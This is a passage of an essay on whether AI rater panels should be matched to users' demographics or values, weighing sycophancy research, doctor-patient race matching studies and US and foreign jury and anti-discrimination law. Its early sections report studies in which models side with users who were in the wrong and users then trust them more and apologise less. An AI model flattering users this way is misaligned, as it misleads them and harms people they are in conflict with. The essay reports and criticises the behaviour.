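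People trusted the model more when it shared their opinion, and they rated it as more competent, warmer and more persuasive. The correlation between people's support for an idea and their trust in a model that also supported it was 0.29, a moderate effect. The same model was behind every conversation, so agreement raised its competence ratings without any change in its actual competence.

Conversations that participants found less persuasive changed their opinions more. Participants moved further toward the model's position when they initially disagreed with it. Part of this difference may be a statistical artifact, because people who give a strong answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time, regardless of what happens in between. Still, participants were poor judges of which assistant had influenced them.

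Eder and colleagues varied the model's opinions and how extroverted it seemed, but not its apparent race, sex or age. Matching a user's personality did not have the same effect as matching their opinions. Introverts trusted the introverted version less than extroverts did.

Agreement matters more when the subject is the user's own behavior. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit's users had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average.

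Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, people imagined being the person at fault in a written conflict and read an AI's response to it. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds. The researchers decided at random whether each person got a model that took their side.

In the conversations about real conflicts, people who talked to the agreeable model rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for the imagined conflicts, at about 2 points and 1.5 points. In both experiments, people trusted the agreeable model more, rated its answers 9% better and were more willing to use it again.

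One possible reason is that the agreeable model's responses were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. But the researchers heard only one side of the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right not to apologize. The study also measured people's intentions rather than their actions.

The researchers varied whether the model agreed with the user and, for the imagined conflicts, whether it sounded like a person or a machine. Participants' demographic traits made almost no difference to the effects. Nobody told participants that the model represented people like them.

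A panel of the user's sex or age would have similar effects only if it agreed with the user much more often than a mixed panel would. That is unlikely on most subjects, because people from the same group agreed only slightly more often in Wang and colleagues' rating data.

Choosing a panel by values is riskier than choosing it by demographics, because it is more likely to entrench the user's bias. Value profiles and past ratings predict a person's judgments better than demographics do, so a panel that shares the user's profile will come closer to repeating what the user already thinks. The better a developer gets at matching, the more the panel will resemble a sycophantic assistant. The manager would get the answer he wanted far more reliably by choosing raters who had tolerated crude jokes in the past than by choosing men.

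### Doctors who share their patients' race

The best evidence that matching can help comes from medicine. In *Does Diversity Matter for Health?*, Alsan, Garrick and Graziani (2019) varied doctors' race at a clinic they set up in Oakland, California. They recruited Black men at barbershops and flea markets, and 637 completed the study. A computer randomly assigned each man to one of 14 male doctors, six Black and eight non-Black.

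Each man first saw his doctor's photo and name on a tablet and chose which preventive services he wanted, such as a blood pressure check or a diabetes test. He then met the doctor and could change his mind. The researchers had told all the doctors to encourage every service.

Men chose about the same number of services whichever doctor's photo they saw on the tablet. After meeting the doctor, those with a Black doctor were 18 percentage points more likely to accept a service. The gap was 20 points for the diabetes test and 26 for the cholesterol test, both of which required a blood sample.

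Alsan and colleagues think better communication explains the result. The men were more likely to talk about their health with a Black doctor, especially if they went on to have a blood test or a flu shot. Dislike of non-Black doctors is a less likely explanation, because it should have affected the men's choices when they saw their doctor's photo, and the men rated both groups of doctors equally highly afterward.

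Twelve visitors who were not Black also went through the clinic, and they were 20 percentage points less likely to accept a blood test or shot from a Black doctor, which suggests that the Black doctors weren't simply more persuasive. Twelve visitors and fourteen doctors are too few to settle the question, although the main result held when the researchers left out the most successful Black doctor and the least successful non-Black one.

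In a separate survey of 1,490 Black and White men, respondents picked a doctor of their own race about half the time when asked who was most qualified. When asked who would understand their concerns, nearly 65% of Black men and 70% of White men picked a doctor of their own race.

The doctors in Oakland all recommended the same tests, so matching improved decisions by making men more likely to accept good advice. Matching would do harm if the advice were bad. Suppose it leads 18 more people out of 100 to follow a recommendation. If the recommendation is right for nine people in ten, about 16 of the 18 benefit and two are worse off. If it is right for only half, nine benefit and nine are worse off, so the extra trust brings no net benefit.

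An AI panel also differs from a doctor because the user never meets it. If an assistant tells the widow that its advice reflects the views of women her age, she learns roughly what the Oakland men learned from the photo, which didn't affect their choices. The conversation was what helped, and a developer could try to reproduce it by having the assistant ask about the widow's worries and explain its advice in familiar terms, without changing whose values the advice follows.

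A systematic review, *Exploring the role of racial/ethnic patient–physician concordance in optimizing health*, found that matching patients and doctors by race had the most consistent benefits for trust, communication and satisfaction. The evidence on patients' health was less consistent, and many of the studies were observational. *Overcoming the Impact of Students for Fair Admission v Harvard* describes the research on why matching helps as inconclusive and argues that health workers need the skills to build good relationships with all their patients.

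### The newborn study and birth weight

A much more dramatic claim about matching turned out to depend on leaving out a variable. *Physician-patient racial concordance and disparities in birthing mortality for newborns* (Greenwood, Hardeman and colleagues, 2020) used records of Florida births from 1992 to 2015. About 0.9% of Black newborns died in the hospital when their doctor was White, compared with 0.4% when their doctor was Black. For White newborns, the figure was 0.3% whether the doctor was White or Black.

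Hardeman said in a University of Minnesota research brief that the study showed the effect of racial matching on the gap in deaths between Black and White newborns. According to the brief, a reduction of this size would prevent about 1,400 deaths a year nationally. The researchers told Science News that the study did not suggest that Black newborns should see only Black doctors.

The doctors were not assigned at random, so the babies who saw Black doctors may have already been healthier. Greenwood and colleagues tried to account for this by adjusting for the 65 most common newborn diagnoses. But Borjas and VerBruggen (2024), in *Physician–patient racial concordance and newborn mortality*, noticed that none of the 65 indicated a birth weight below 1,500 grams (about 3.3 pounds). Such babies are rare, and hospitals record their condition under 30 different codes, so no single code was common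 enough to make the list. Yet these babies accounted for 81% of deaths among Black newborns nationally in 2007.

Borjas and VerBruggen repeated the analysis on the same records, which cover about 1.86 million babies. The table shows how much a Black doctor appeared to change a Black newborn's risk of death, in percentage points. Each row includes the adjustments from the rows above it.

| Adjustments | With the 65 common diagnoses | With very low birth weight instead |
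|---|---|---|
| None | −0.49 | −0.49 |
| Insurance and the baby's health | −0.35 | −0.12 |
| Date of birth | −0.33 | −0.13 |
| Hospital | −0.25 | −0.06 |
| Changes at each hospital over time, and the individual doctor | −0.14 | −0.03 |

In the right-hand column, the last two estimates are too small to distinguish from zero.

Birth weight matters so much because White doctors treated more of the smallest Black babies. Among Black newborns, 3.37% of those with White doctors had a very low birth weight, compared with 1.42% of those with Black doctors. Among White newborns, the figures were 1.12% with White doctors and 1.26% with Black doctors. The gap between Black and White newborns was therefore 2.25 percentage points among White doctors' patients and 0.16 points among Black doctors' patients.

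A very low birth weight raised a baby's risk of death by about 18 percentage points, whatever the doctor's race. Leaving it out therefore creates a false effect of about

18 × (0.0016 − 0.0225) = −0.38 percentage points,

which is more than three-quarters of the original −0.49. The other adjustments shrink what remains.

Adjusting for something the doctor influenced could hide a real benefit. If White doctors' patients caught more infections in the hospital, for example, adjusting for infections would remove part of that harm from the estimate. Birth weight doesn't have this problem, because it is fixed before the doctor begins treating the newborn.

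Borjas and VerBruggen's result doesn't rule out an effect of the doctor's race. Their estimate was −0.03 percentage points, with a margin of error from about −0.11 to +0.04. Because the average death rate among Black newborns was only 0.8%, matching could still reduce deaths by about a seventh. But the original study already gave a reason to doubt the effect. Greenwood and colleagues found no benefit for mothers, who can talk to their doctors, even though communication was the most likely explanation for the benefit in Oakland.

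A company could make the same mistake with AI panels. If users tended to choose matched panels for simple questions and mixed panels for difficult ones, the matched panels would appear to give better advice. The company should assign panels at random, or at least compare answers to the same questions.

### When a panel adds knowledge

A panel improves an answer when its members have relevant experience that the user lacks. If they only share the user's opinion, they make the user more confident without giving any new reason for that confidence.

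This often favors a panel of people unlike the user. Carol Moseley-Braun's background helped the Senate because her colleagues had not noticed what was wrong with the Confederate emblem. Twelve people with her background would have told her what she already knew. The manager probably knows how men like him react to a crude joke but is less likely to know how it affects a woman who has to work with the man who told it, so he would learn more from women. But if a male employee complains about a humiliating initiation by other men, men on the panel would be useful because some may have been through something similar.

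The widow's case is different because some women her age have lived with their adult children and she has not. But her plan also depends on her son's wife, and a panel of older women might overlook the wife's concerns, just as the agreeable model's responses in Cheng and colleagues' experiments tended to overlook the other person. She would probably learn more if the panel also included people who had taken in a parent.

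She also needs to hear the panel's reasons. If someone warns her that she may have little say in how the household spends her money, she can ask her son about it before she moves. A tally showing only that eight of twelve women would advise her to go gives her nothing to check. Jury learning produces only predicted votes, so it can show that a group disagrees with her but not what its members know.

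Researchers could test whether matched panels give better advice by using decisions whose results are already known. For example, they could ask women who moved in with their children three years ago whether they regret it. Panels of older women, of people who have lived in such households and of the general public would read what each woman knew before she moved and predict her answer. If the older women did no better than the general public, matching by age would have added no useful knowledge. The researchers would need about 350 cases for each kind of panel to reliably tell one that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 60%, or fewer if every panel judged the same cases.

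## What jury law forbids, and why

Suppose a test showed that men judge harassment complaints more accurately than women do. A company might see that as a good reason to choose an all-male panel, but an American lawyer could not use the same finding to choose a jury. The US Supreme Court has banned peremptory strikes based on race since 1986 and on sex since 1994, and it does not allow them for the sake of accuracy.

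### The three steps of a Batson challenge

James Batson, a Black man, stood trial in Kentucky for burglary and receiving stolen goods. The prosecutor used peremptory strikes to remove all four Black potential jurors, which left an all-White jury. When Batson's lawyer objected, the judge replied that the two sides could "strike anybody they want to". The jury convicted Batson.

Objections like his almost never succeeded at the time. Under *Swain v. Alabama* (1965), many courts required a defendant to show that prosecutors had removed Black jurors in case after case, although some courts kept no record of jurors' race. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that defendants could rely on what happened at their own trials. A judge now handles a Batson challenge in three steps:

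1. The side that objects points to facts that suggest discrimination, such as a pattern of strikes against Black jurors.
2. The lawyer who made the strikes gives a reason for each one that has nothing to do with race.
3. The side that objects can argue that these reasons are pretexts, meaning false reasons that hide the real one, and the judge decides whether they are.

At the second step, a prosecutor can't say that he expected Black jurors to favor a Black defendant, because that treats race itself as evidence of bias. Almost any other reason is enough at this stage. In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), the Court accepted a prosecutor's complaint about a juror's long hair and beard as race-neutral.

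In *Batson*, the Court repeated a principle from *Strauder v. West Virginia* (1880), which overturned a law that let only White men serve on juries. A defendant has a right to a selection process that excludes nobody because of race, but no right to a jury "composed in whole or in part of persons of his own race". An AI user who chose a panel matching their own demographics would therefore get something that no American defendant can demand.

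### Who is injured

The Court described three injuries in *Batson*. The first is to the defendant, because a jury protects people from prosecutors and judges who abuse their power, and it protects them less well if the prosecutor can remove everyone of their race. The second is to the excluded juror, whom the prosecutor has treated as unfit because of race, although fitness to serve depends on the individual. The third is to the community, because people lose confidence in courts that exclude jurors because of race.

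The injury to jurors doesn't depend on who is on trial, so the Court could extend the rule. Larry Joe Powers, a White man, faced murder charges in Ohio. The prosecutor used seven of ten strikes on Black people, and the state argued that Powers could not object because he was White. In *Powers v. Ohio* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that jury service is most citizens' best opportunity, apart from voting, to take part in democracy, and that nobody should lose it because of race. Excluded jurors could sue, but few would go to that trouble over one trial, so the Court let defendants of any race object on their behalf.

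In *Powers* the Court also rejected the argument that strikes based on race are fair if jurors of every race run the same risk of being struck. It compared this argument to *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), which had allowed racially segregated railway cars. A company that offered every group its own panel might similarly argue that the system is fair because each panel excludes somebody. The reasoning in *Powers* suggests that offering everyone the same choice would not prevent the injury to excluded raters, if being left off a panel injures them at all.

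The next cases extended the rule to people who don't work for the government. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection restricts governments and usually doesn't apply to private companies. Thaddeus Edmonson, a Black construction worker, sued a concrete company over an injury, and the company used two of its three strikes on Black potential jurors. In *Edmonson v. Leesville Concrete Co.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that private parties in civil cases can't strike jurors because of their race either. The Court reasoned that a company striking jurors uses a power the government gave it, in a government courtroom, to help form a body that will exercise the government's authority.

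A year later, the Court applied the rule to criminal defendants in *Georgia v. McCollum* (1992). The defendants were White people accused of assaulting two Black people in a county that was 43% Black. The prosecutors expected about 18 Black people among 42 potential jurors, and the defense had 20 strikes, enough to remove all 18. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented, arguing that a criminal defendant is the government's opponent and can hardly be acting on its behalf. The majority gave more weight to the harm to excluded jurors and to public confidence, which is just as great when the defense discriminates.

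### A stereotype can be accurate and still be illegal

In *J.E.B. v. Alabama* (1994), the state sued a man, J.E.B., for child support. According to U.S. Courts' *Facts and Case Summary*, the state used peremptory strikes on nine of the ten men who might have served on the jury, and J.E.B. struck the tenth. He used his other strikes on women but could not remove them all, so the jury was twelve women, who found that he was the child's father.

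Alabama argued that men might sympathize with a man in J.E.B.'s position and women with the mother. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the state could not strike jurors because of their sex. The majority said that even if such a stereotype had some truth or statistical support, it could not justify doing so.

One reason is that even an accurate generalization misjudges many individuals. If 70% of men would have favored J.E.B., two or three of the nine men the state removed probably would not have, but they lost their places anyway. Lawyers also have a better way to find out what potential jurors think, because they or the judge can question each one. The majority was also concerned about history. States had long kept women off juries by claiming that they were too delicate or belonged at home, and strikes based on sex rely on similar assumptions about men and women.

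O'Connor voted with the majority but acknowledged a disadvantage for lawyers, who would have to act as though a juror's sex makes no difference even though, in her view, it can. She cited research showing that women are somewhat more likely than men to convict in rape trials, which the meta-analysis by Schutte and Hosch also found. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented, thought a difference in outlook between men and women was a legitimate reason for a strike.

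If the manager's panel were a jury, he could not defend choosing twelve men by showing that men and women judge crude jokes differently. He would have to ask potential jurors what they think of such jokes.

The ban doesn't cover every trait that an AI user might choose. Lawyers in federal courts can generally strike jurors because of their age, occupation or political opinions. The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether they can strike someone for belonging to a religion. Some lower courts forbid that but allow strikes over a specific belief that would affect the juror's judgment. These distinctions don't depend on how well a trait predicts votes. Lawyers can strike jurors for their politics, which is among the best predictors in the rating data. Race and sex usually predict little, but the Court forbids strikes based on them because of how governments have used them to exclude people.

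### Why the rule is hard to enforce

In a concurring opinion in *Batson v. Kentucky*, Justice Thurgood Marshall predicted that the decision would not end discrimination. A prosecutor can nearly always find another reason to remove a juror, and a judge who rejects that reason is in effect calling the prosecutor a liar. Prosecutors may also be unaware of their own bias. Marshall wanted to abolish peremptory strikes in criminal trials.

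The number of Black jurors struck in one trial is rarely enough to show whether the prosecutor discriminated. Suppose a prosecutor strikes 30% of potential jurors without considering race, and five of the potential jurors are Black. By chance, the prosecutor would strike at least three of the five in 16% of trials and at least four in 3%. Mild discrimination would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance in a single trial.

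Lawyers who object to a strike therefore compare individual jurors. If a prosecutor says he struck a Black woman because her brother had been in prison, they look for a White juror he kept whose brother had also been in prison. This comparison is often the only way to prove that the stated reason is a pretext, but it works only if the judge is willing to consider it.

In 2004, Terry Pitchford and another Black teenager robbed a grocery store in Mississippi, and the White owner was shot and killed. Pitchford faced the death penalty. At his trial, the prosecutor struck four of the five Black potential jurors, and Pitchford's lawyers made a Batson challenge. The prosecutor said that one of the four had come back to court 15 minutes late, two had brothers with convictions for violent crimes, and the last was a young, unmarried father, like Pitchford.

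The judge called each reason race-neutral, then skipped the third step and went on to the defense's strikes. When Pitchford's lawyers raised the subject again at the end of jury selection, he said their objection was already in the record. A jury of eleven White people and one Black person convicted Pitchford and sentenced him to death. The county was about 40% Black. A random draw of twelve people from a population with that make-up would have only a 2% chance of including fewer than two Black people.

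The Mississippi Supreme Court held that Pitchford had given up his right to argue pretext because his lawyers had not made the argument at trial. In *Pitchford v. Cain* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the state court's decision was unreasonable. The majority thought the trial judge had prevented the lawyers from making the argument and then assured them that their objection was preserved.

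Federal law lets federal courts overturn a state court's decision only in narrow circumstances. The four dissenters did not defend the strikes, but they thought Pitchford had not met that standard. His lawyers had complained at trial about how many Black jurors the prosecutor removed, but had not compared those jurors with White ones. One of the lawyers later said she had failed to challenge the prosecutor's reasons as pretexts.

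The majority sent the case back to the lower courts without finding that the prosecutor had discriminated. By then, 22 years had passed since the robbery, and a fair hearing on his reasons would be difficult. Memories fade, and it was too late for a judge to watch him explain himself at the time.

As Shea Denning notes in *Case Summary*, the same prosecutor and trial judge had taken part in *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019). The state tried Curtis Flowers six times for the same murders. Across those trials, the prosecutor struck 41 of the 42 Black potential jurors he could have removed, a pattern that would have been much harder to prove from one trial. The Supreme Court overturned the last conviction.

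### Changing the test or abolishing the strikes

In 2018, Washington State made the rule easier to enforce. Under its General Rule 37, a judge must refuse a peremptory strike if an objective observer could view race or ethnicity as a factor in it. This observer knows that unconscious bias has kept people off juries, so the judge can block the strike without finding that the lawyer meant to discriminate.

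The rule also lists reasons that judges should presume invalid because lawyers have often used them to exclude minority jurors. They include distrusting the police, living in a high-crime neighborhood, having a child outside marriage and being close to someone with a criminal conviction. This list would have cast doubt on three of the four strikes in Pitchford's case, those against the unmarried father and the two jurors with convicted brothers.

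California followed with a law that has applied to criminal trials since 2022. A judge must refuse a strike if there is a substantial likelihood that an objectively reasonable person would view a protected trait, such as race, sex, sexual orientation or religion, as a factor in it. The law also lists reasons that are presumed invalid. A lawyer who gives one of them must show by clear and convincing evidence that it is unrelated to a protected trait and bears on the juror's ability to be fair.

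These rules catch more discrimination but also block some strikes made in good faith. A prosecutor may sincerely worry about a juror who distrusts the police, whatever the juror's race. Washington and California accept this tradeoff because Black people have more often had the experiences that lead to such distrust, so striking jurors for it can remove many Black jurors even when the same standard applies to everyone.

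Arizona avoided the problem of judging lawyers' motives by abolishing peremptory strikes in 2022. In *Justice system actors' perceptions of the elimination of peremptory challenges in Arizona*, Fradella, Spohn and colleagues (2025) surveyed 195 people who work in the state's legal system. Judges supported the change, largely because they thought it made jury selection more efficient. But trial lawyers regretted losing control over who served and thought this loss had made trials less fair.

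England had already abolished defendants' peremptory strikes in 1988. Each defendant had three, and critics objected that defendants tried together could combine theirs to reshape the jury. Four defendants, for example, could remove twelve people. Prosecutors kept the power to make potential jurors "stand by", but official guidelines restrict it to unusual cases, such as some involving national security.

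Canada abolished peremptory strikes in 2019, after the trial of Gerald Stanley, a White farmer in Saskatchewan accused of murdering Colten Boushie, a 22-year-old Cree man. Stanley's lawyers reportedly struck every potential juror who looked Indigenous, and the jury acquitted him. Jury selection for Pardeep Singh Chouhan's murder trial was due to begin on the day the change took effect. Chouhan argued that the change was unconstitutional because defendants from racial minorities needed these strikes to remove jurors they suspected of prejudice.

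In *R v Chouhan* (2021), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the abolition of peremptory challenges. The majority held that defendants have a right to an impartial jury but not to any particular method of choosing one. Courts still summon jurors at random, lawyers can challenge them for cause, and judges can warn juries about bias. Judges can also set a juror aside to maintain public confidence in the courts, although members of the Court disagreed about whether judges could use this power to make a jury more diverse.

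### What defendants can lose

There is a serious argument for peremptory strikes, and it is strongest when the defendant belongs to an unpopular minority. Strikes for cause often miss prejudiced jurors because they seldom admit their prejudice. Suppose 10% of potential jurors are strongly prejudiced against a defendant and hide it. A random jury of twelve has a 72% chance of including at least one such juror. Serious cases usually require a unanimous verdict, so that juror could at least block an acquittal. A lawyer who notices a hostile stare or an evasive answer can use a peremptory strike to remove the juror without having to prove anything.

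*Batson* leaves this protection in place, since a lawyer may still strike someone for staring, but abolishing peremptory challenges removes it. To make up for the loss, Arizona expanded the questioning of potential jurors, which gives lawyers more chance to find grounds for removing someone for cause. *Evaluating the Elimination of Peremptory Challenges in Arizona*, based partly on interviews with public defenders, whose clients have the most to lose, concludes that the reform is workable and that other states should consider it.

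A harder question is whether minority defendants alone should be allowed to strike jurors by race. The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund urged the Court in *McCollum* to treat a Black defendant who strikes White jurors differently from a White defendant who strikes Black ones. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the Court's result because of earlier decisions, but he predicted that Black defendants would regret the ruling.

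An example shows why the two cases differ. Suppose 28 people remain after the strikes for cause, three of them Black, and the defense has ten peremptory strikes and the prosecution six.

| Who may strike by race | Average number of Black jurors out of twelve |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.3 |
| Only the defense, which strikes ten White people | 2 |
| Both sides, and the prosecution strikes all three Black people | 0 |

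A lawyer can easily strike every member of a small minority from a jury but can't strike the whole majority. Banning strikes by race for everyone therefore protects minority defendants from the worst result, a jury with no one of their race, although letting only them strike by race would help them more.

The Court refused to make that exception because it would have meant removing some jurors because of their race. The White people the defense removed might have been fair. A defendant's fear of prejudice is reasonable, but acting on it by race means judging individual jurors by their group. Fukurai's proposal to revive the half-foreign jury raises the same conflict.

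### The pool must be representative, but the jury need not be

The fair cross-section rule makes courts pay attention to which groups are missing from the jury pool. It doesn't require what *Batson* forbids, because it doesn't apply to the twelve people who decide the case.

The Supreme Court established the modern rule in *Taylor v. Louisiana* (1975). Louisiana called women for jury service only if they had volunteered in writing. In the district where Billy Taylor stood trial, women made up 53% of those eligible to serve but no more than 10% of the list from which the court drew names. Taylor could object even though he was a man, because he had a right to a jury pool drawn from the whole community.

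*Duren v. Missouri* (1979) turned this principle into a test. A defendant has to show that the underrepresented group is distinctive, that its share of jury pools is not fair and reasonable compared with its share of the community, and that the shortage results from how the court chooses people for those pools. The defendant does not have to show that anyone intended to discriminate. The state can then justify the system by showing that it serves an important interest.

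The Court has never required a jury itself to mirror the community, which it said in *Batson* would be impossible in such a varied society. A jury of twelve can't contain a proportionate share of every race, religion, age group and occupation, and a jury of six, which the Constitution also permits, has even less room. In *Holland v. Illinois* (1990), the Court confirmed that the cross-section rule doesn't restrict peremptory strikes, which are limited instead by equal protection.

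A pool can therefore satisfy the cross-section rule and still produce an all-White jury by chance. Courts fix an unrepresentative pool mainly by adding names from other lists. A federal court in Michigan instead removed some people who were not Black from its list so that Black people's share would match the population. An appeals court ruled this unconstitutional in *United States v. Ovalle* (1998). Unlike adding names, removing them this way denies individuals a chance to serve because of their race.

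An AI developer could follow the same approach by recruiting raters widely, checking which groups are missing and then drawing panels at random. Jury learning instead lets a moderator reserve seats for particular groups on the panel itself.

### A judge who balanced a jury

Excluding a group from a jury differs from trying to include several groups. In *United States v. Nelson* (2002), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, considered a judge's attempt to seat both Black and Jewish jurors.

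In 1991 a car with a Jewish driver hit two Black children in Crown Heights, Brooklyn, and one of them died. A crowd gathered, and some of its members attacked Yankel Rosenbaum, a Jewish man who had nothing to do with the accident. He died of stab wounds. A state jury acquitted Lemrick Nelson of the murder. The federal government then charged Nelson and Charles Price, who had urged the crowd to attack Jews, with violating Rosenbaum's civil rights.

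The federal trial judge, David Trager, wanted a jury whose verdict both communities would accept. He particularly wanted to seat Juror 108, a Jewish man who had been disappointed by Nelson's acquittal. When Trager asked him whether he could give the defendants a fair trial, the man answered, "I don't know. I honestly don't know." The defense asked Trager to remove him for cause, but Trager refused.

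Juror 108 was originally an alternate. When a Black juror fell ill, the judge also moved a White juror off the main jury and filled the two places with a Black alternate and Juror 108, skipping alternates who were ahead of them. The resulting jury had three Black members and two with a Jewish background. The prosecution, the defense lawyers and both defendants agreed to the plan in court. The jury convicted both men.

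The Second Circuit overturned the convictions and ordered a new trial. The defendants had accepted a biased juror in exchange for a juror chosen by race, and the court held that this improper offer made their agreement invalid. All three judges agreed that Juror 108 should not have served and that choosing jurors by race and religion was improper, however good the motive. The majority did not decide whether choosing jurors this way violated the Constitution or only the standards that appeals courts can impose on trial judges. It also left open whether the defendants' agreement would have been enough if every juror had been impartial.

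Judge Chester Straub dissented from the decision to grant a new trial. Nelson and Price had preferred this jury to the one they would otherwise have faced, and he saw no reason to give them a second chance just because it had convicted them. He would have upheld the convictions and warned other courts not to repeat the plan. The majority replied that if the defendants' agreement could excuse the plan here, agreement could also excuse it in later cases. Straub thought a clear warning would prevent that.

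The defense could still have removed Juror 108 with a peremptory strike but chose not to. His case supports the argument that such strikes are useful, since the trial judge had refused to remove a man who openly doubted his own fairness.

Trager's reasoning was close to one of the best arguments for mixed panels, that people trust a decision more when several groups took part in it. But his method shows the danger of pursuing trust directly. He cared so much about how the jury would look that he seated someone who might not be fair. He also said he would like to seal the discussion of Juror 108, which might have kept the public from learning how he had obtained the jury.

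English courts have also refused to let judges arrange a jury's racial make-up. In *R v Ford* (1989), the Court of Appeal held that a judge could not remove suitable jurors to create a multiracial jury. A 2001 official review of the criminal courts proposed reserving up to three places for ethnic minority jurors in some cases where race was important, but the government did not adopt the idea.

### The "colorblind" order of June 2026

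The US Supreme Court has since become more hostile to government decisions based on race, even those meant to help minorities. Bloomberg Government's *Conservative Justices Extend 'Colorblind Constitution' Embrace* (2026) connected the Court's decisions on college admissions and election maps to an unsigned order of June 2, 2026, in which the majority referred to "our colorblind Constitution".

The phrase appears only in passing in that order, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allen v. Milligan* (2026). In the opening sentence, the Court describes an earlier decision, *Louisiana v. Callais*, as resolving a tension between the Constitution and some claims under the Voting Rights Act. The order temporarily allowed Alabama to use a congressional map with one majority-Black district. A lower court had blocked the map as intentionally discriminatory. Three justices dissented, and the majority did not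 discuss juries.

The order therefore leaves jury law unchanged, but it makes a future defense of racial balancing less likely to succeed. Lawyers could cite the idea of a colorblind Constitution against a judge who reserves seats for Black jurors as well as against a prosecutor who removes them. Judges must still notice race to enforce *Batson*, because they cannot detect a pattern of strikes against Black jurors without knowing which jurors are Black.

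### When the parties leave the courtroom

The Second Circuit also said in *Nelson* that agreement between the parties could not make this kind of selection acceptable. If it could, two people in a contract dispute could ask for a jury drawn entirely from their own religion, and a willing judge could provide one. The court objected that the judicial system "belongs not to the parties but to the nation".

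The same two people may instead agree to arbitration, where a private person or panel decides their dispute. The Second Circuit accepted that they could then choose arbitrators of any race or religion. The court's distinction between arbitration and jury trials depends on who has agreed to the arrangement and whose authority the deciders use. The manager has no public authority, but unlike the parties to an arbitration, he would be choosing deciders for employees who never agreed to them.

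## Where choosing people by identity is allowed, and where AI users should be refused it

In 1981 two Ismaili Muslims, Mr Jivraj and Mr Hashwani, signed a joint venture agreement that required any dispute to go to three arbitrators, all respected members of the Ismaili community. The venture ended in 1988, and a panel chosen under the agreement divided most of its assets. Twenty years later Hashwani claimed that Jivraj still owed him more than $4.4 million. He wanted a retired non-Ismaili judge to hear the claim, and argued that the religious requirement had become illegal discrimination.

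In *Jivraj v Hashwani* (2011), the UK Supreme Court upheld the requirement. The rules that Hashwani relied on covered employment, and the Court held that arbitrators are not the parties' employees, because they work independently and must not favor either side. Four of the five justices added that the requirement would have been legal even if the rules had applied, because the Ismaili community had its own religious tradition of settling disputes and both men could reasonably expect to trust an Ismaili panel. The parties did not have to prove that only Ismailis could do the job.

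The clause gave neither man an advantage, since both were Ismailis and had agreed to it. When the parties come from different countries, international arbitration rules often call for an arbitrator who shares neither side's nationality. A lower court's ruling for Hashwani had also put those rules in doubt, and some parties dropped them from their contracts, according to the law firm CMS's *International Arbitration*.

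Parties can also object to the pool of arbitrators. In 2018 the rapper and businessman Jay-Z asked a New York court to halt an arbitration over a clothing trademark because he had found almost no Black arbitrators on the American Arbitration Association's roster for large cases. The judge paused the case, and Jay-Z withdrew his request after the association offered more Black candidates. The court never decided whether the roster was illegal. His complaint resembled a fair cross-section claim in that he wanted the association to add people to the pool, but unlike a defendant, he could then help choose the arbitrators from it.

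### Customers who want a certain kind of worker

Brenda Chaney was a certified nursing assistant (CNA) at an Indiana nursing home. Her daily assignment sheet noted that one resident "Prefers No Black CNAs." Chaney once found this resident on the floor, too weak to stand, and had to search the building for a White colleague to help her. The home argued that it was respecting residents' right to choose who cared for them.

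Judge Williams (2010), writing for a federal appeals court in *Chaney v. Plainfield Healthcare Center*, rejected that argument. Under Title VII, the main US law against job discrimination, an employer can't treat workers differently by race because its customers want it to. Courts have let patients choose carers of their own sex because undressing in front of the opposite sex affects their privacy, but Williams saw no similar interest in a carer's race. She also noted that Indiana law might have required the nursing home to let in a White aide whom the resident hired with her own money, but this did not change the home's duty to its own staff.

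An even closer precedent for AI panels comes from telephone campaigning. In 1994 a marketing company in Alabama made calls urging people to vote. When political clients asked, the company had Black employees call Black voters and White employees call White voters, with different scripts and in separate rooms. The theory was that voters would identify more readily with voices of their own race, according to the Northern District of Alabama's decision in *Ferrill v. Parker Group, Inc* (1997). Shirley Ferrill, a Black temporary worker, sued the company.

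The trial court found no evidence of racial hostility by The Parker Group, but the company still lost. In *Ferrill v. The Parker Group Inc*, Judge Alaimo (1999) explained for the appeals court that assigning work by race is intentional discrimination whatever the motive. Ferrill couldn't sue the company under Title VII because an agency employed her, so she relied on Section 1981, a post-Civil War law that bans racial discrimination in contracts. She kept $500 in compensation but lost $4,000 in punitive damages because the company had shown no malice.

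The ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft are testing how far customers can choose drivers by sex. Lyft began matching women with women drivers in 2023. Uber started its US program in August 2025 and extended it nationwide in March 2026. A woman can request a woman driver or set a general preference for one, and women drivers can ask for women passengers.

Two male drivers sued Uber in California. Almond and Ruud (2025) argued in *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Unruh Civil Rights Act* that the option takes work away from men and reinforces the stereotype that men are dangerous. The Unruh Act bans sex discrimination by businesses in California, even when the intention is good. Bloomberg Government's *Men Suing Uber, Lyft Over Women's Safety Feature Bet on Novel Claim* (2026) reported that the companies were likely to defend the programs as essential for safety. Lawyers expected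 a court to ask whether less restrictive measures, such as better background checks, would be enough. One lawyer pointed out that women who had accused Uber drivers of assault were blaming the company for not offering such matching sooner.

Almond and Ruud claimed that women drivers can reach every passenger, while men can reach only the male half. How much work men lose depends on how busy drivers are. Suppose 100 drivers, 20 of them women, share 100 rides, and half of the passengers are women. If every driver has time for only one ride, men get one each whatever the passengers prefer. But if every driver has time for two rides and every woman asks for a woman driver, the women drivers take 40 rides and men average 0.75 rides each instead of one. Raters from a demographic group could lose paid work in the same way if many users chose panels that excluded that group.

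No court has settled the question. A judge sent the drivers' claims against Uber and Lyft to arbitration in May 2026, and the drivers then dropped their proposed class actions, according to the Daily Journal's *Uber, Lyft male discrimination proposed class actions dismissed* (2026). Male passengers filed a separate suit against Uber in April, according to Kim's *Uber's Safety Program For Women Biased, Male Riders Say* (2026).

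### Hiring raters, reusing their judgments and simulating them

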